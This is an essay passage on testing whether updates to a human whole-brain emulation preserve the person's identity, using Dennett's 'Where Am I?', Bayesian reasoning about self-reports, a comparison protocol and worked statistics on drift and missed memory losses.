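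### Dennett's switch

In Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons move his brain into a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio. Technicians also build a computer copy of the brain, called Hubert, and feed it the same signals. They compare the outputs of the two for weeks and find them identical. Dennett can then switch control of his body between the brain and Hubert, and he feels no change, even when he does it in the middle of a sentence.

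Years later, at the end of a lecture, Dennett again flips the switch between his brain and the computer, and a different voice cries out in relief. The two had drifted slightly apart two weeks earlier, and the gap had quickly grown. Since then, one had been trapped, feeling everything the body felt but unable to move it. The Dennett giving the lecture had no idea that the other existed.

While the two systems agreed, he noticed no difference because they behaved identically. He also noticed nothing during the last two weeks, but by then there was a second, desperate mind. He sincerely reported feeling fine in both periods. The technicians could have caught the drift on the day it began if they had kept comparing the outputs.

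Background noise would soon make a real brain and its copy diverge, so engineers would have to compare their typical behavior.

### Why asking the emulation is weak evidence

A recompiled emulation of a woman inherits the old version's memories and habits of speech. If asked whether she is the same person, she will remember her childhood and her wedding and say yes. She would probably give the same answer whether the update had changed nothing, made her less patient, or erased a summer she seldom thinks about.

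An emulation's report that she feels the same after an update is weak evidence that the update was harmless, but a report that she feels different should be taken seriously. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all updates are harmful, and that she reports feeling the same after 99% of harmless updates and 95% of harmful ones. If she reports feeling the same, the probability that the update was harmless rises only from 50% to 51%. If she reports feeling different, the probability that it was harmful rises from 50% to 83%.

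To notice that she had become impatient, the woman would have to compare her current reactions with her past ones. Klein believes that people store summaries of their own traits separately from the episodes behind them, which would explain how D.B. could describe himself. If so, she might go on calling herself patient because the old summary had survived the update. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues think that amnesic patients work out their traits afresh by introspection (*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, 2016). If they are right, she would have a better chance of noticing the change.

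Patients with dementia are often unaware of their own decline, which is partly why Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives. People with mild Alzheimer's can also keep a strong sense of continuity while they lose memories. According to *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2025 review, they rate their self-defining memories as just as central to their identity as healthy older people do.

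A defender of emulations can reply that human testimony has the same limit. A man who wakes from surgery says he is the same person because he has the old memories, and he would say so even if surgeons had replaced his brain with an exact duplicate. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone whose apparent memories perfectly matched a dead man's life. Klein points out that this match would not show that they were the same person.

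This is a good reply to anyone who trusts people's reports and dismisses an emulation's merely because it is a program. But it shows only that both kinds of testimony are weak on this question. An emulation's testimony is also filtered in a way that a person's testimony after a night's sleep is not. Engineers would presumably reject any update that made the emulation complain, so the versions that reach the public would all claim continuity, whatever else had happened to them.

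Engineers can restart a saved version of an emulation from a year earlier and ask it the same questions as the current one, which nobody can do with a living person.

### Comparing the old version with the new

A test of an update could go as follows.

1. Save a complete snapshot of the old version. Choose the tests and the pass marks before running anything.
2. Start many runs of both versions from the snapshot, each with different random numbers. Play them all the same recorded sights and sounds, because runs that could look around freely would soon be seeing different things. Then put each one in an identical virtual room and let it act.
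3. Compare the average firing rates, irregularity and correlations of each small group of neurons, over at least 15 minutes of brain time, since Dasbach and colleagues found 10 seconds too short. Silence the same neurons in both versions and compare what happens.
4. Ask several hundred questions about the woman's life, including whether each memory feels like hers. Score the new version against the old version's answers, because the old version also forgets and invents things.
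5. Offer choices that involve honesty, kindness, risk and patience, and count how often each version picks each option.
6. Teach both versions some new faces and a new skill, and test them again after weeks of simulated time.
7. Let relatives talk to both versions without knowing which is which.

Engineers should set aside some test questions while they build the new version, or they may tune it to pass the test. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same precaution for brain models, which researchers check against recordings they did not use to fit the models.

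The tests could also measure a sense of self indirectly. People usually remember a word better if they have just considered whether it describes them. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* reports that this advantage can vanish when someone loses memories of their past. Engineers could measure the advantage in both versions without asking the woman how she feels.

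The learning test would be the hardest to carry out. If the old version ran 65 times slower than a brain, a month of its life would take more than five years to simulate. Each run would also build up a month of its own memories, and deleting the run would destroy them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the woman makes 100 choices between a small treat now and a bigger one next week. She takes the small treat an average of 30 times in runs of the old version and 34 times in runs of the new one. The standard deviation between runs is 4.6 for both versions.

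The pass mark comes from how much the old version differs from itself. If engineers took two sets of *n* runs of the old version, the averages of the two sets would differ by less than

$$1.96 \times 4.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

in 95% of cases. For single runs this comes to 12.7 choices, so a difference of 4 passes easily. For sets of 25 runs it is 2.5, and the new version fails. She has become more impatient, though no single conversation would reveal it.

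With enough runs, even a trivial difference would make the update fail, so engineers must also decide how big a change they will accept. Suppose they accept a change of up to 5 choices, because the woman's score used to vary by about that much between a good week and a bad one. With 25 runs of each version, the true change probably lies between 1.5 and 6.5, so they can't tell whether it is within the limit. With 400 runs of each, it probably lies between 3.4 and 4.6, and the update passes.

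Whether 5 was a sensible limit is not a statistical question. A bad week ends, but this change would last until somebody corrected it.

### Losses the tests would miss

Tests would often miss rare memory losses. If an update destroyed one memory in a thousand and the engineers asked about 200 memories at random, they would have an 82% chance of missing every loss. They would need to ask about roughly 3,000 memories to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Some memories also come back only with the right prompt, such as a smell or a tune. Similarly, her behaviour in a laboratory may not show what she would do in a rare situation, such as a fire.

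Small changes could also add up unnoticed. If ten updates in a row each added 4 impatient choices per 100, every update would pass, but she would go from taking the small treat 30 times in 100 to taking it 70 times. Comparing her with a ten-year-old snapshot would not show whether the updates were responsible, because she would also have changed through living. Engineers could instead put that snapshot through all ten updates and compare the result with the original. This would reveal the accumulated error, except where it affected only synapses she had formed since the snapshot.

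None of the tests measures experience itself. The woman's scores would be the same even if Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia arguments were wrong.

### The body and its hormones

Comparing two versions of an emulation cannot reveal what both lack, and they are most likely to lack a body. When Dennett's narrator loses radio contact with his body, he panics, but without a pounding heart or the tingle of adrenaline. Because his brain is in the vat, he can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk. An emulation would have similar gaps unless engineers modelled what the blood does to the brain. Someone who no longer felt a rush of fear might take more risks and come to think of herself as brave.

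According to Zanichelli and colleagues, experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation needs the whole body. Fino and colleagues cite brain-imaging research that links depersonalisation to poor integration of signals from inside and outside the body. This link is only a correlation, but it suggests that an emulation with no heartbeat or breathing to sense might feel unreal to itself.

The usual reply is that people lose limbs, sight or hearing and remain themselves, and the surveys support this. In the 2014 study of the old friend, participants thought moderate hearing loss would alter his true self by 37% and a loss of feeling in the arms or legs by 44%, compared with 74% for becoming racist. The relatives of ALS patients, who had watched the patients' bodies fail over years, saw the least change in the person.

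These are outsiders' judgements, however, and all the patients still had hearts, guts and glands that sent signals to the brain. Their cases show that a self can survive losing movement or one sense, but not that it can survive losing every signal from the body at once, which no living person has done. Many amputees still feel the missing limb, so an emulated brain without a body might feel a whole phantom body.

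A virtual body with a heartbeat, hunger and hormones would avoid the most extreme case. To find out whether it was good enough, engineers would need to know what the woman was like before the scan. They could give her the same questions and choices every week for several months, and the first emulation would pass if its responses differed from hers by no more than hers had varied from week to week. This test would be rougher than comparing runs from a snapshot, because she would remember the questions from one week to the next.
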